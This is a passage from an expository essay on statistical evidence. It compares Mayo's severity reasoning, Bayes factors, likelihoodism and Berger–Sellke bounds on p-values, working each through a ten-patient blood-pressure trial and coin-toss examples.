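Lakens's position gives little help to a scientist who wants to know what one experiment has shown. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, try to provide that help without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. They compare a test to a set of scales. If several well-calibrated scales show no change in a person's weight over a month, it is reasonable to conclude that the person has gained almost nothing, because these scales would have shown a gain if there had been one. Such conclusions are also rarely wrong in a long series of weighings, but that is not what justifies this one.

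Mayo and Cox hold that data are strong evidence against H0 if and only if a result less discordant with H0 would very probably have occurred had H0 been true. For z = 2.3 in the two-sided test, that probability is 0.979, or one minus the p-value. They add that p must be "properly computed", because a bad assumption can also make it small.

The principle also explains why searching for significance weakens evidence. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of true nulls, the smallest p-value has a 64% chance of being 0.05 or less, so on its own it is poor evidence of a real effect. Mayo and Cox contrast this with searching a DNA database for a match to a criminal's sample. There, the many comparisons don't make a misleading result likely, and each failed match makes the eventual match more convincing by ruling out another person.

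### Severity, worked through

Mayo's term for a test's capacity to expose a mistake is severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if the test would very probably have produced a result less favourable to the claim had the claim been false. In the drug trial, suppose the claim is that θ exceeds some value θ′. The claim is false for every θ up to θ′, and the hardest of these values to rule out is θ′ itself, so the calculation uses that value:

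severity of "θ > θ′" = Φ(z − √n × θ′ / σ),

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

With σ set to 1, effects are in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 10 mmHg in this trial. For the claim "θ is above 0.5" and z = 2.3, we get 2.3 − 3.16 × 0.5 = 0.72, and the area under the standard normal curve to the left of 0.72 is 0.76.

| Claim about θ, with σ = 1 | The same claim in mmHg | Severity at z = 2.3 | Severity at z = 2.9 |
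|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | above 0 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| above 0.2 | above 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| above 0.5 | above 5 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| above 1 | above 10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

With z = 2.3, the data are good grounds for saying that the drug raises blood pressure, and fairly good grounds for saying that it raises it by more than 2 mmHg. They are poor grounds for claiming more than 10 mmHg, because if the true effect were exactly 10 mmHg, the average would be higher than the observed 7.3 mmHg 81% of the time.

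Severity can be low when power is high. The two-sided test has a power of 0.89 against an effect of 10 mmHg, but the claim that the effect is at least that large has a severity of only 0.19. A test that easily detects an effect of 10 mmHg will also reject for many smaller ones, so rejection alone is weak evidence that the effect is so large, though researchers sometimes treat it as good evidence when the test is powerful.

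The sample size matters for the same reason. With 1,000 patients, z = 2.3 corresponds to an average rise of only 0.73 mmHg. The p-value is still 0.021, but the severity of "above 2 mmHg" drops from 0.95 to 0.00003. Calculating the severity prevents a researcher from reading a small p-value in a huge trial as a sign of a large effect.

The same reasoning applies to results that fail to reach significance. Discussing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of confirmation, Neyman warned that it would be "dangerous" to treat a failure to reject H0 as confirming it if the test had little chance of detecting an important effect. Suppose the ten patients show an average rise of 1.6 mmHg, so that z = 0.5. The claim that the effect is at most 10 mmHg then has a severity of 0.996, compared with 0.86 for at most 5 mmHg and 0.55 for at most 2 mmHg. The trial therefore rules out large effects but provides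 almost no evidence about whether the drug has a small one.

A null result can support a theory. Some rivals to general relativity predicted that the Earth and the Moon would fall towards the Sun at slightly different rates, but general relativity predicts no difference. Between 1969 and 1975, physicists timed signals travelling to the Moon and back and found no difference. Mayo and Cox count this as good evidence that the effect is absent, because the measurements were precise enough to have revealed it. The result supports general relativity on this prediction but does not test its others.

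The severity of "θ > θ′" is one minus the one-sided p-value for the null θ ≤ θ′, so the severity curve contains the same information as Fisher's p-value function. The claim with a severity of 0.95 is that θ exceeds the lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval, here about 2.1 mmHg. A Bayesian who uses a flat prior for θ would also get the table's figures, but would call them the posterior probabilities of the claims. Mayo rejects that reading. She uses no prior, and takes 0.95 to describe how well the test would have exposed the claim if it were false.

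### Can a calculation that assumes the null count against it?

A common complaint is that the p-value cannot count against the null because its calculation assumes that the null is true. The science writer Robert Matthews made this complaint in March 2026, in an article on the tenth anniversary of the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values. Mayo (2026), in *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”*, replied that it would also rule out proof by contradiction, which disproves a claim by first assuming it. For example, to prove that there is no smallest positive rational number, a mathematician assumes that there is one and calls it q. But q/2 is a smaller positive rational number, so the assumption is false.

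The reply refutes the complaint as Matthews put it. We can assume a hypothesis provisionally to work out its consequences, and those consequences can count against it. With p = 0.021, the null hypothesis predicts, with probability 0.979, a less extreme result than the one observed, and that prediction fails.

But the comparison with mathematics has the same weakness as Fisher's disjunction, because z = 2.3 is possible even if the drug is inert. Mayo and Cox warn against rejecting a hypothesis merely because the data are improbable under it, since any result described in enough detail is improbable. Unlike a valid proof by contradiction, which never refutes a true statement, a test at the 5% level rejects one true point null in twenty.

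New information can also weaken a statistical rejection, whereas no further fact can weaken the completed proof about q. The rejection may lose its force if it turns out that the researcher ran 19 other tests, or that the data are even less probable under every plausible alternative. Replication can strengthen the rejection. If the null is true, the probability that two independent trials both give p-values of 0.021 or less is 0.00044. But replication does not remove an error that both trials share, such as a faulty blood-pressure monitor.

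### When z = 2 and z = 10 get the same report

A strict follower of Neyman can answer Fisher and Jeffreys's objection to a fixed α by saying that the procedure is equally reliable whether z is 2 or 10. That answer is consistent, but a scientist who obtained z = 10 and reported only a rejection at 5% would be throwing away information. Pearson did not want to do this, and wrote in 1947 that no responsible statistician facing an important investigation would follow "an automatic probability rule".

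In her comment on Berger, Mayo agrees that the central weakness of Neyman–Pearson tests is the lack of an assessment made after the data are in, and she offers severity as the remedy. Severity depends on the observed data, so the same test with the same α can support different conclusions. In the trial with ten patients, the claim that the effect exceeds 10 mmHg has a severity of 0.12 when z is 2 and almost exactly 1 when z is 10.

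Mayo's remedy gives up Neyman's requirement that the average of the reported errors match the average of the actual ones. The severity of "θ > 0" at z = 2.3 is 0.989, and the remaining 0.011 is the one-sided p-value. Quoting 0.011 as the procedure's error rate would understate that rate. Berger had concluded in 1985 that p-values can have no long-run frequency interpretation. Mayo's *P-values as Frequentist Measures* attributes this conclusion to the assumption that an error probability must be fixed in advance and justified by its long-run performance. If she is right, 0.011 is a legitimate error probability, but it is how often a test with a cut-off at 2.3 would reject if the drug were inert. A reader who wants to meet Neyman's requirement must still rely on α, or find a way to make error rates depend on the data.

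## Jeffreys and the Bayesians: probabilities of hypotheses instead of tail areas

Both α and severity describe how a test behaves. Jeffreys wanted the probability of the hypothesis itself, given the data. Bayes' theorem gives this probability, but only if the investigator names a rival hypothesis and assigns prior probabilities to both hypotheses. Fisher objected to both requirements. Like Jeffreys, Neyman insisted on a rival hypothesis, but he objected to the prior probabilities.

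### From prior odds to posterior odds

Reading the bar as "given", Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(H0 | data) = Pr(data | H0) × Pr(H0) / Pr(data)

Pr(H1 | data) = Pr(data | H1) × Pr(H1) / Pr(data).

Pr(data) appears in both lines, so it cancels when we divide the first by the second:

Pr(H0 | data) / Pr(H1 | data) = [Pr(H0) / Pr(H1)] × [Pr(data | H0) / Pr(data | H1)].

The left side is the posterior odds on the null, the first bracket is the prior odds and the second is the Bayes factor, BF01.

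With a prior density g(θ) for the effect size, the average in the denominator is

Pr(data | H1) = ∫ Pr(data | θ) g(θ) dθ.

Suppose that in the drug trial with z = 2.3, H1 allows only effects of 5, 10 and 20 mmHg and gives them equal weight. The data are 10.9 times as probable under an effect of 5 mmHg as under no effect, 9.7 times as probable under 10 mmHg and 0.004 times as probable under 20 mmHg. The average is 6.9, so BF01 is 0.15, and with even prior odds the null has a posterior probability of 0.13. Dropping the 20 mmHg effect from H1 raises the average to 10.3 and lowers BF01 to 0.10.

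### Five heads in five tosses

Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, show how much depends on the rival hypothesis. Someone tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. If the coin and the tossing are fair, the probability of five heads is 1/32, so the one-sided p-value is 0.031 and the S-value is 5 bits.

One rival explanation is that the coin has two heads. Five heads are then certain, and the data favour this explanation over fair tossing by 32 to 1. Another is that the tosser always starts with heads up, which slightly raises the chance of heads. Aust and colleagues use an earlier experimental estimate to give that chance a prior distribution with mean 0.515 and standard deviation 0.008. The data favour this explanation over fair tossing by only 1.17 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The p-value is 0.031 in both comparisons.

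If the fifth toss had been tails, the p-value would have been 0.19, a modest conflict with the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But the same data would have been conclusive evidence for a fair coin over a two-headed one, which can't land tails.

Even a likelihood ratio of 32 to 1 may not convince anyone. If one coin in ten thousand has two heads, the posterior odds after five heads in a row are still about 312 to 1 that the coin is ordinary.

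### The tail-area objection

In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys agreed with the idea behind significance tests, that we should not accept a law when the data depart widely from its predictions. He also agreed that a low probability for the observations cannot be the criterion for rejecting a hypothesis, because it would reject every hypothesis. A Bayesian comparison avoids this problem because the tiny factors that come from describing the data in detail cancel. Pearson and Fisher avoided it by using the tail area, which includes the probability of every more extreme result.

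Jeffreys objected that a test based on the tail area may reject a true hypothesis "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". He called this a remarkable procedure, and thought the absence of those results might more reasonably count as evidence for the hypothesis.

The psychologist Richard Morey gives an example in a comment on a blog post about the objection. Two null hypotheses give the observed result a probability of 0.049. The first gives larger results a probability of zero, and the second gives them 0.02. The p-values are therefore 0.049 and 0.069, so a test at the 5% level rejects the first hypothesis but not the second, because the second gave some probability to larger results that did not occur.

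Mayo (2016) replies to Jeffreys in the post *Sir Harold Jeffreys’ (tail area) one-liner*, arguing that including the tail makes a null harder to reject, because the larger results must be improbable as well as the observed one. A result one standard error above zero has a one-sided p-value of 0.16, and no tester would reject the null on the ground that a result of four standard errors might have occurred. She also repeats Fisher's point from the tea experiment that a rare result means little if chance often produces better ones.

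The statistician Laurie Davies adds in the comments that a hypothesis cannot usefully predict a single value of a continuous quantity, but it can predict a range, such as −1.96 to 1.96 for z, and be right 95% of the time. An observed value outside the range is an outcome the hypothesis predicted would not happen.

Davies's reply works for Neyman's tests, because the investigator fixes the range in advance. It helps a Fisherian who reports p = 0.021 as a degree of evidence less, since nobody had predicted that z would stay below 2.3. Morey's two hypotheses are also still a problem for that use of p, because the actual result was equally probable under both.

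The use of tail areas matters less in practice than Jeffreys's language suggests. He proposed judging a result by the height of the probability curve at the observed value, relative to its peak. The height is 13.5% of the peak at two standard errors and 1.1% at three. He admitted that fixed limits on the height would lead to practically the same decisions as fixed limits on p. The use of tail areas therefore explains little of the gap between his 0.28 and Fisher's 0.021.

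### The likelihood principle

The likelihood principle generalizes Jeffreys's view that only the actual observations matter. Under this principle, two data sets that give proportional likelihood functions for the same parameter carry the same evidence about it. Bayesian updating satisfies the principle when the prior is fixed independently of the sampling plan. If one likelihood function is three times the other at every θ, the 3 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the Bayes factor and cancels.

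P-values violate the likelihood principle. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells a story by the statistician John Pratt. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that their mean is 7. He then finds that the voltmeter reads only up to 10. No reading came near that limit, but the p-value has to account for samples in which one would have reached it. The engineer says that she had a second meter for high voltages and would have used it, so the original p-value stands. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician has to redo his analysis. This astonishes her, because she learned exactly the same thing about the tubes either way, and the likelihood function is the same throughout.

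A frequentist can correctly answer that the procedure has different error rates with and without the second meter, but the engineer is asking about the tubes she measured. The principle also makes the reason for stopping data collection irrelevant, a consequence many frequentists reject.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two assumptions that many frequentists find plausible. The first is that a summary that keeps all the information about the parameter, such as the average blood-pressure change when σ is known, also keeps all the evidence. The second is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that is run matters. His theorem troubled frequentists because the likelihood principle rules out the methods they favour. Several statisticians and philosophers, including Mayo, have since disputed the theorem.

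### Where the prior comes from, if there is one

Objective Bayesians choose priors by formal rules, so that two analysts with the same problem get the same answer. Jeffreys, Berger and the Amsterdam psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers belong to this school. Berger uses "objective" only as a label and leaves open whether any approach to statistics deserves it. One drawback, which Chugg and colleagues point out, is that some of the formal rules make the prior depend on the sampling plan, so the resulting Bayes factor violates the likelihood principle.

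Conventional priors can also give overconfident answers. Gelman (2015), himself a Bayesian, complains that probabilities derived from noninformative priors, which are meant to add as little information as possible, tend to be too strong. In the drug trial, a flat prior gives a probability of 0.989 that the drug raises blood pressure. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, which would suit a field where most new compounds have little effect, gives 0.89.

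Subjective Bayesians such as Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley take the prior to be one person's degree of belief. The rules of probability constrain those beliefs. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5 should be willing to pay £1.10 for two bets that together pay exactly £1. But the rules don't determine a single prior, so two consistent people can read the same trial and disagree about the drug.

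Likelihoodists want to report evidence without a prior. They rely on the law of likelihood, which Etz's *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox* quotes from the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards. Under this law, data support one hypothesis better than another if the first has the higher likelihood, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how much better. The law goes further than the likelihood principle, which requires proportional likelihoods to count as equal evidence but gives no measure of that evidence.

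The statistician Richard Royall is the best-known recent likelihoodist. According to Mayo's *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests*, he distinguishes what to believe, how to act and what the data show. Royall leaves belief to Bayesian posteriors and action to Neyman and Pearson's methods, and uses likelihood ratios only to assess what the data show.

### Publishing the whole likelihood function

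*Report likelihoods, not p-values*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, turns this view into a proposal for journals. Papers would report the likelihood of their data under a wide range of hypotheses, and each reader would supply a prior. If six tosses give five heads and then a tail, the likelihood of a coin with a chance θ of heads is θ⁵(1 − θ). This is 1.6% for a fair coin and 5.9% for one that lands heads 75% of the time, favoring the biased coin by 3.8 to 1. A reader who began with odds of 20 to 1 for the fair coin would lower them to about 5 to 1. After a second, independent study with the same result, the odds would be 1.4 to 1.

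The essay expects several benefits. Independent studies can be combined simply by multiplying their likelihood functions. No threshold separates a publishable result from a failure, so a ratio in favour of the null is as worth publishing as one against it. Likelihood functions also make disagreement obvious when, for example, three studies all reject the null but their curves peak at quite different effect sizes.

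The site's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues in a companion dialogue, *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, that papers should never report posteriors, because an experimenter can't know all the other relevant evidence and next week's paper may change the odds. He also shows how likelihoods alone can mislead. Whatever sequence 20 coin tosses produce, it is about a million times more likely if someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence than if the coin is fair. He dismisses the rigging hypothesis because there are about a million sequences to choose from, which makes the prior probability of that particular one being rigged tiny.

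A Bayesian reader can give that answer, but a likelihoodist who is asked only what the evidence shows cannot. Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) makes this her main complaint, because one can nearly always construct a rival after the fact that fits the data better than the null. Royall replies that anyone who finds the result disturbing has prior beliefs that conflict with the evidence. His reply is consistent, but it means calling a million-to-one ratio strong evidence for something no sensible person would believe. The Arbital proposal avoids the problem only if readers supply priors and penalise hypotheses tailored to the data.

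### One-sided claims and wrong models

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability. Many scientific claims are composite, meaning that they cover a range of values, so they have no single likelihood. In one of Royall's own examples, which Mayo quotes against him, a new treatment succeeds in nine of 17 patients. The old treatment succeeds about 20% of the time, and researchers hope that the new one will reach 80%.

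The natural question is whether the new success rate is above 20%. A one-sided test answers it directly, with p = 0.0026. Likelihood methods give several answers, depending on how they treat the range from 20% to 100%:

| Alternative to a success rate of 20% | Likelihood ratio against 20% |
|---|---|
| 80%, the rate the researchers hoped for | 4 to 1 |
| All rates above 20%, averaged with equal weight | 33 to 1 |
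| 53%, the rate that fits best | 91 to 1 |

Royall concludes that a genuine test must have a single point as its alternative. Mayo objects that he has turned a limitation of his method into a requirement for everyone else. Bayesians average the likelihood over the possible rates, which requires a prior. The best-fitting rate can be used without a prior, but this favours the alternative because the investigator picks the rate after seeing the data.

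The Arbital proposal handles this better than Royall's because readers can do the averaging themselves from a published curve. The averaging is easy when the only unknown is a success rate, but much harder when the claim is only that some bounded quantity has a mean of 0.5, with no assumption about the shape of its distribution. A Bayesian then needs a prior over an infinite-dimensional set of distributions, as Chugg and colleagues note.

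A likelihood function can also mislead when every hypothesis being compared is wrong. The Arbital essay concedes that its curve for biased coins leaves out a coin that alternates between heads and tails. If such a coin gives ten heads and ten tails, the curve peaks at a fair coin, whose likelihood is 18 times that of a coin with a 75% bias towards heads.

The essay suggests that something has gone wrong if the data are far less likely under every hypothesis than would be expected if that hypothesis were true. This check fails here because a fair coin gives every sequence of 20 tosses the same probability, so the alternating sequence is no less likely than any other. A p-value based on the number of switches between heads and tails does detect the problem, because a fair coin would switch all 19 times in only about two of every million runs of 20 tosses. But someone has to think of counting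 switches, and anyone who did could instead add the alternating coin to the list of hypotheses. Both methods need the raw sequence, which the essay also urges researchers to publish.

### How much the prior on the effect matters

The main objection to Bayes factors is that the answer depends on the prior given to the alternative. Fisher and Neyman thought such a prior difficult or improper to choose. The usual Bayesian reply is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with a range of priors and reporting how the answer changes. For the ten-patient trial, suppose that under H1 the effect has a normal prior centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. Then

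BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp[−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)], where k = nτ²/σ².

The posterior probabilities in the table start from even odds.

| τ (mmHg) | BF01, z = 2.3 | Posterior probability of H0, z = 2.3 | BF01, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.005 |

At z = 2.3, priors with τ between 5 and 20 mmHg all cast moderate doubt on the null, but with τ = 50 the data slightly favour it. A formula that Aust and colleagues take from Jeffreys explains the reversal. When the prior is wide, BF01 is roughly the density of the observed average under the null divided by the prior density at that average. Doubling τ from 50 to 100 mmHg halves the prior density there, which doubles BF01 to about 2.3. An extremely wide prior therefore shifts the result of a test towards the null, though it usually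 does little harm in estimation.

Subject knowledge can narrow the range. Setting τ = 50 implies that nearly a third of drugs that have any effect would shift average blood pressure by more than 50 mmHg, which no cardiologist would believe. Frequentists need similar knowledge to choose the effect size for a power calculation, but a bad choice there leaves the Type I error rate at 5%, whereas a bad prior changes the Bayesian's reported conclusion. At z = 4, the result counts against the null under every prior in the table, and by more than 100 to 1 under all but the narrowest.

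Jeffreys also put a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero, a choice that varying τ does not change. Senn (2015), in *Double Jeopardy?*, observes that much Bayesian work omits this lump. For example, a well-known paper on clinical trials by David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar considers four kinds of prior, from sceptical to enthusiastic, all smooth. For z = 2.3 and τ = 5 mmHg, a Bayesian with the lump gives "no effect" a posterior probability of 0.22. A Bayesian who drops the lump but keeps the same normal curve gives a probability of only 0.026 that the drug fails to raise blood pressure, close to Fisher's 0.021.

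## Does a p-value near 0.05 overstate the evidence?

Many researchers treat p = 0.05 as fairly strong evidence against a null hypothesis. A Bayesian who puts a lump of prior probability on the null usually finds the evidence weak, but a critic can always attribute the size of this disagreement to the Bayesian's prior. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, avoided that argument by asking how strong the evidence could be under the prior least favorable to the null.

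### The smallest possible Bayes factor

The denominator of the Bayes factor is an average of the likelihood over possible effect sizes, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. For a normal mean, the likelihood is highest at the sample mean, and its value at the null is exp(−z²/2) times that maximum. Therefore

BF01 ≥ exp(−z²/2), whatever the prior on the effect.

At z = 1.96, where p = 0.05, the limit is 0.146. The data are then at most 6.8 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and with even prior odds the null keeps a probability of at least 0.13. The alternative reaches this limit only if its prior puts all its weight on the average that the trial went on to observe, which in the ten-patient drug trial means predicting a rise of exactly 6.2 mmHg.

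Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, raised the lower limit on the Bayes factor by allowing only priors that a neutral investigator might use. They first required the prior to be symmetric about zero. The symmetric prior least favourable to the null puts half its weight on a rise of 6.2 mmHg and half on an equal fall. The fall explains the data very badly, so the limit doubles to 0.29. They next required a single peak at zero, so that a larger effect is never more probable than a smaller one. The least favourable prior of this kind is flat between −8.8 and 8.8 mmHg, and it raises the limit to 0.41. The formula −e p ln p, which uses only the p-value, gives almost the same number.

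The table shows the lowest posterior probability that the null can have, starting from even odds.

| p-value | z | Any prior | Symmetric | Symmetric, single peak | Normal, centred on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.645 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.960 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2.576 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 3.291 | 0.0044 | 0.0088 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

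The ratio of the limit to the p-value grows as p falls. With a symmetric, single-peaked prior, the limit is about six times p at 0.05 and 18 times p at 0.001. But a probability of 0.018 would still cast serious doubt on the null, so the practical dispute is mostly about results near 0.05.

A Bayesian would have to give the null a prior probability of only 0.15, and also use the symmetric prior least favorable to the null, to bring its posterior probability down to 0.05 when p = 0.05. Berger and Sellke thought nobody would accept such an analysis. They also warned that a low lower bound on the posterior doesn't justify rejection, because the posterior under a realistic prior may be much higher. They suggested, as a rough guide, reading z = 2 as mild evidence, z = 3 as significant and z = 4 as highly significant.

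They expected the objection that p = 0.05 was never meant as an absolute measure of evidence. They replied that people test a hypothesis to find out whether it is true, and that no elementary textbook they knew of explained how weak the evidence at 0.05 can be. This criticism applies less to modern Fisherians, who compare p = 0.05 to only about four heads in a row. But even that comparison overstates the evidence if the rival explanation is a two-headed coin. Four heads favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 16 to 1, whereas the drug trial's result favours any given effect size over no effect by at most 6.8 to 1.

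### How often results near 0.05 come from true nulls

Berger and Sellke also put their case in terms of frequencies, for readers who distrust priors. Jeffreys had mentioned an astronomers' rule that differences of up to two standard errors usually disappear when better observations arrive, while differences of three or more usually persist. Berger and Sellke imagined an astronomer who checks this rule against old records, in which half of the null hypotheses tested had turned out to be true.

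The astronomer selects the tests with |z| between 1.96 and 2. A true null produces such a result with probability 0.0044, and no effect size produces one with probability above 0.016. At least 22% of these results must therefore have come from true nulls. The figure is 22% rather than 13% because the astronomer includes deviations in both directions, while any one effect produces deviations mainly in its own direction.

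Berger later put a program online that simulates a long series of such tests. If half the nulls are true, at least 22% of the results with p near 0.05 come from true nulls, and typically more than 50% do. If 90% of the nulls are true, the figures are at least 72% and typically more than 90%. Berger took the 90% from Jonathan Sterne and George Davey Smith, who estimated it for the hypotheses tested in epidemiology.

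*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) explains the result by comparing how often true and false nulls produce p-values in the same narrow range. A true null produces a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of tests. The next table gives the chance of a p-value in that range for drugs with various real effects, tested on ten patients. The last column assumes that half of all drugs are inert and the other half have the effect in that row.

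| True effect | In standard errors | Chance of p between 0.04 and 0.05 | Share of such results from inert drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 mmHg | 0.5 | 1.4% | 42% |
| 3.2 mmHg | 1 | 2.3% | 30% |
| 6.3 mmHg | 2 | 3.7% | 21% |
| 12.6 mmHg | 4 | 0.5% | 66% |

The p-value rarely falls as low as 0.05 when the true effect is small, and usually falls well below it when the effect is large. Even the most favourable effect makes a p-value near 0.05 only 3.7 times as likely as it is under the null.

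The lower limit of 22% is firmer than the figure of 50%, because the lower limits hold for any mixture of real effects, while the 50% depends on which mixtures are typical. Sellke and colleagues wrote "typically close to 50%", and Berger later wrote "over 50%". None of the first three rows reaches 50%. If the real effects follow a normal curve centred on zero, the share of true nulls exceeds 50% only when the curve's standard deviation is more than about 6.5 standard errors, or about 20 mmHg in this trial.

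### Near 0.05 is not the same as at or below 0.05

People often quote another calculation alongside these, although it measures something different, the share of rejections that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which concern real effects, with α = 0.05 and 80% power. They will detect 80 of the real effects and wrongly reject 45 of the 900 true nulls. Of the 125 rejections, 45 are false, or 36%.

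That 36% is an average over all significant results, from those with p-values just under 0.05 to those with p-values far below it. If each real effect is just large enough to give 80% power, sorting the same 125 rejections by p-value shows how much the percentage varies.

| p-value | From true nulls | From real effects | Share from true nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 9 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 27 | 18.3 | 60% |
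| 0.001 to 0.01 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 23% |
| below 0.001 | 0.9 | 31.3 | 3% |
| All at or below 0.05 | 45 | 80 | 36% |

Quoting the 36% overstates the evidence from a study with p = 0.045, because that figure also reflects studies with much smaller p-values, and it understates the evidence from a study with p = 0.0005. Sellke and colleagues call it an "egregious mistake" to report p = 0.049 only as p < 0.05, because the two statements convey very different information.

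Berger and Sellke attribute most of the conflict between p-values and posterior probabilities to the same substitution. At p = 0.05, using the tail area means treating the data as if we knew only that z was 1.96 or more, rather than exactly 1.96. They compare this to a weighing scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light. If the scale sticks, the true weight is somewhere above 100, which is stronger evidence of a heavy object than an ordinary reading of exactly 100.

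Guth and Namjoo (2023), in *Bayesian questions with frequentist answers*, work out what a Bayesian would conclude from the weaker information. The posterior probability of a theory is its prior probability times the p-value under that theory, divided by the average p-value over all the theories considered. Suppose the drug either does nothing or raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg, with even prior odds. The probability of an average rise of at least 7.3 mmHg is 0.011 if the drug does nothing and 0.81 if it works. A Bayesian who learns only that the rise was at least 7.3 mmHg gives the null a probability of 0.013, whereas one who learns that it was exactly 7.3 mmHg gives it 0.093.

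### One-sided questions

In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987), published in the same journal issue as Berger and Sellke's paper, George Casella and Roger Berger (not the James Berger of the simulation) argued that the fault lay with the lump of prior probability. They observed that experimenters usually want to know whether the new treatment is better, not merely whether there is a difference.

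The null hypothesis is then θ ≤ 0, and a prior that is symmetric about zero gives each side a probability of one half without singling out any value. For a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the posterior probability of the null is

Φ(−z √(k / (1 + k))), where k = nτ²/σ².

As τ grows, k/(1 + k) approaches 1 and the expression approaches Φ(−z), the one-sided p-value. With ten patients and z = 2.3, the null's probability falls from 0.11 when τ is 2 mmHg to 0.014 when τ is 10 mmHg, close to the one-sided p-value of 0.011. Casella and Berger proved that, for normal data and several other kinds, the p-value is the lowest posterior probability that any symmetric, single-peaked prior can give. For some other distributions, such as the Cauchy, the posterior probability can be below p.

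The p-value matches the posterior probability of the null only at the low end of the range. James Dickey, a discussant, thought the result supported Berger and Sellke, because reasonable priors give the null a probability above the p-value. Casella and Berger replied that they only had to show that the p-value need not overstate the evidence.

Another discussant, Carl Morris, showed when the match is close. In his example, Candidate Allen wants to know whether he is ahead in a two-way race, and past candidates of his party have nearly always received between 40% and 60% of the vote. Three polls each give a one-sided p-value of about 0.021. Berger and Sellke then reused the numbers for a different problem, comparing two new treatments when there is an even chance that neither has any effect.

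| Sample size | Share observed | Probability that Allen is behind | Probability that neither treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 57.5% | 0.047 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 52.3% | 0.024 | 0.39 |

For the election, the p-value is far too low in the small poll and about right in the large one. The small poll has little power to detect the modest leads Allen could realistically have. If his true support is 55%, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects his lead 11.5% of the time with 20 voters and 99.8% of the time with 2,000. Morris concluded that p-values work well when the test has good power against plausible effects.

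His conclusion fails for the two treatments, where the two-sided p-value is about 0.042. The sample of 2,000 has high power, yet the null hypothesis still has a probability of 0.39. The last two columns differ only because of the lump of probability at 50%, since both use the same normal curve for the remaining probability.

The number of tails matters much less. Casella and Berger kept a one-sided alternative, θ > 0, and put half the prior probability on exactly zero. With z = 1.645 and a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the null's posterior probability is at least 0.21. They argued that such a prior is not impartial. If the null covers all values at or below zero and the data suggest a positive effect, zero is the null value that fits the data best, so putting all the null's probability there favours the null "as much as possible".

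### Is the lump of probability warranted?

Their argument shows that a lump of prior probability at zero is biased if the real question is whether θ is above or below zero, but it doesn't apply if zero itself is a serious possibility. Berger and Sellke give the example of a trial of vitamin C against the common cold. Most people are ready to believe vitamin C does no harm, but many also think it does little or nothing. Spreading the null's probability evenly over all harmful effects would misrepresent what they believe.

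Stephen Vardeman, another discussant, doubted that scientists hold beliefs of this shape. Physicists asked to sketch their beliefs about the speed of light would draw a smooth curve around the best current value, with no spike. He thought good scientists treat theories as useful fictions, and are reluctant to abandon one because changing theories is difficult, not because they think the theory is probably exactly true. His argument may be right about physical constants, but it is less convincing about vitamin C, where "no effect" is a realistic possibility.

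Mayo raises a different objection in *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian Retreat*. Berger's simulation starts from an assumed share of true nulls. To apply that share to a particular hypothesis, such as one about how the Sun deflects light, we would have to treat the hypothesis as a random draw from an urn of nulls. Mayo calls this a fallacy and says it makes a hypothesis innocent "by association" with others that nobody has yet refuted.

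Her objection works against calling 0.5 the frequentist probability of a particular null, but it is weaker against using the simulation to judge a policy. A journal that publishes every result with p near 0.05 draws on a pool of hypotheses, and its editors can reasonably ask how many of those results are false. But someone with specific evidence about the deflection of light should use that evidence instead of the pool's average.

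Mayo also fears that a high prior would protect established theories. Newton's followers had good reason to give his prediction for the deflection of light a probability above one half, so they could have dismissed a significant departure from it. This is a danger with borderline results but not with strong ones. Suppose a Bayesian gives a null a prior probability of 0.9 and then observes z = 5 in a sample of 100. With a normal prior of standard deviation σ on the effect, the null's probability falls to about 0.0004.

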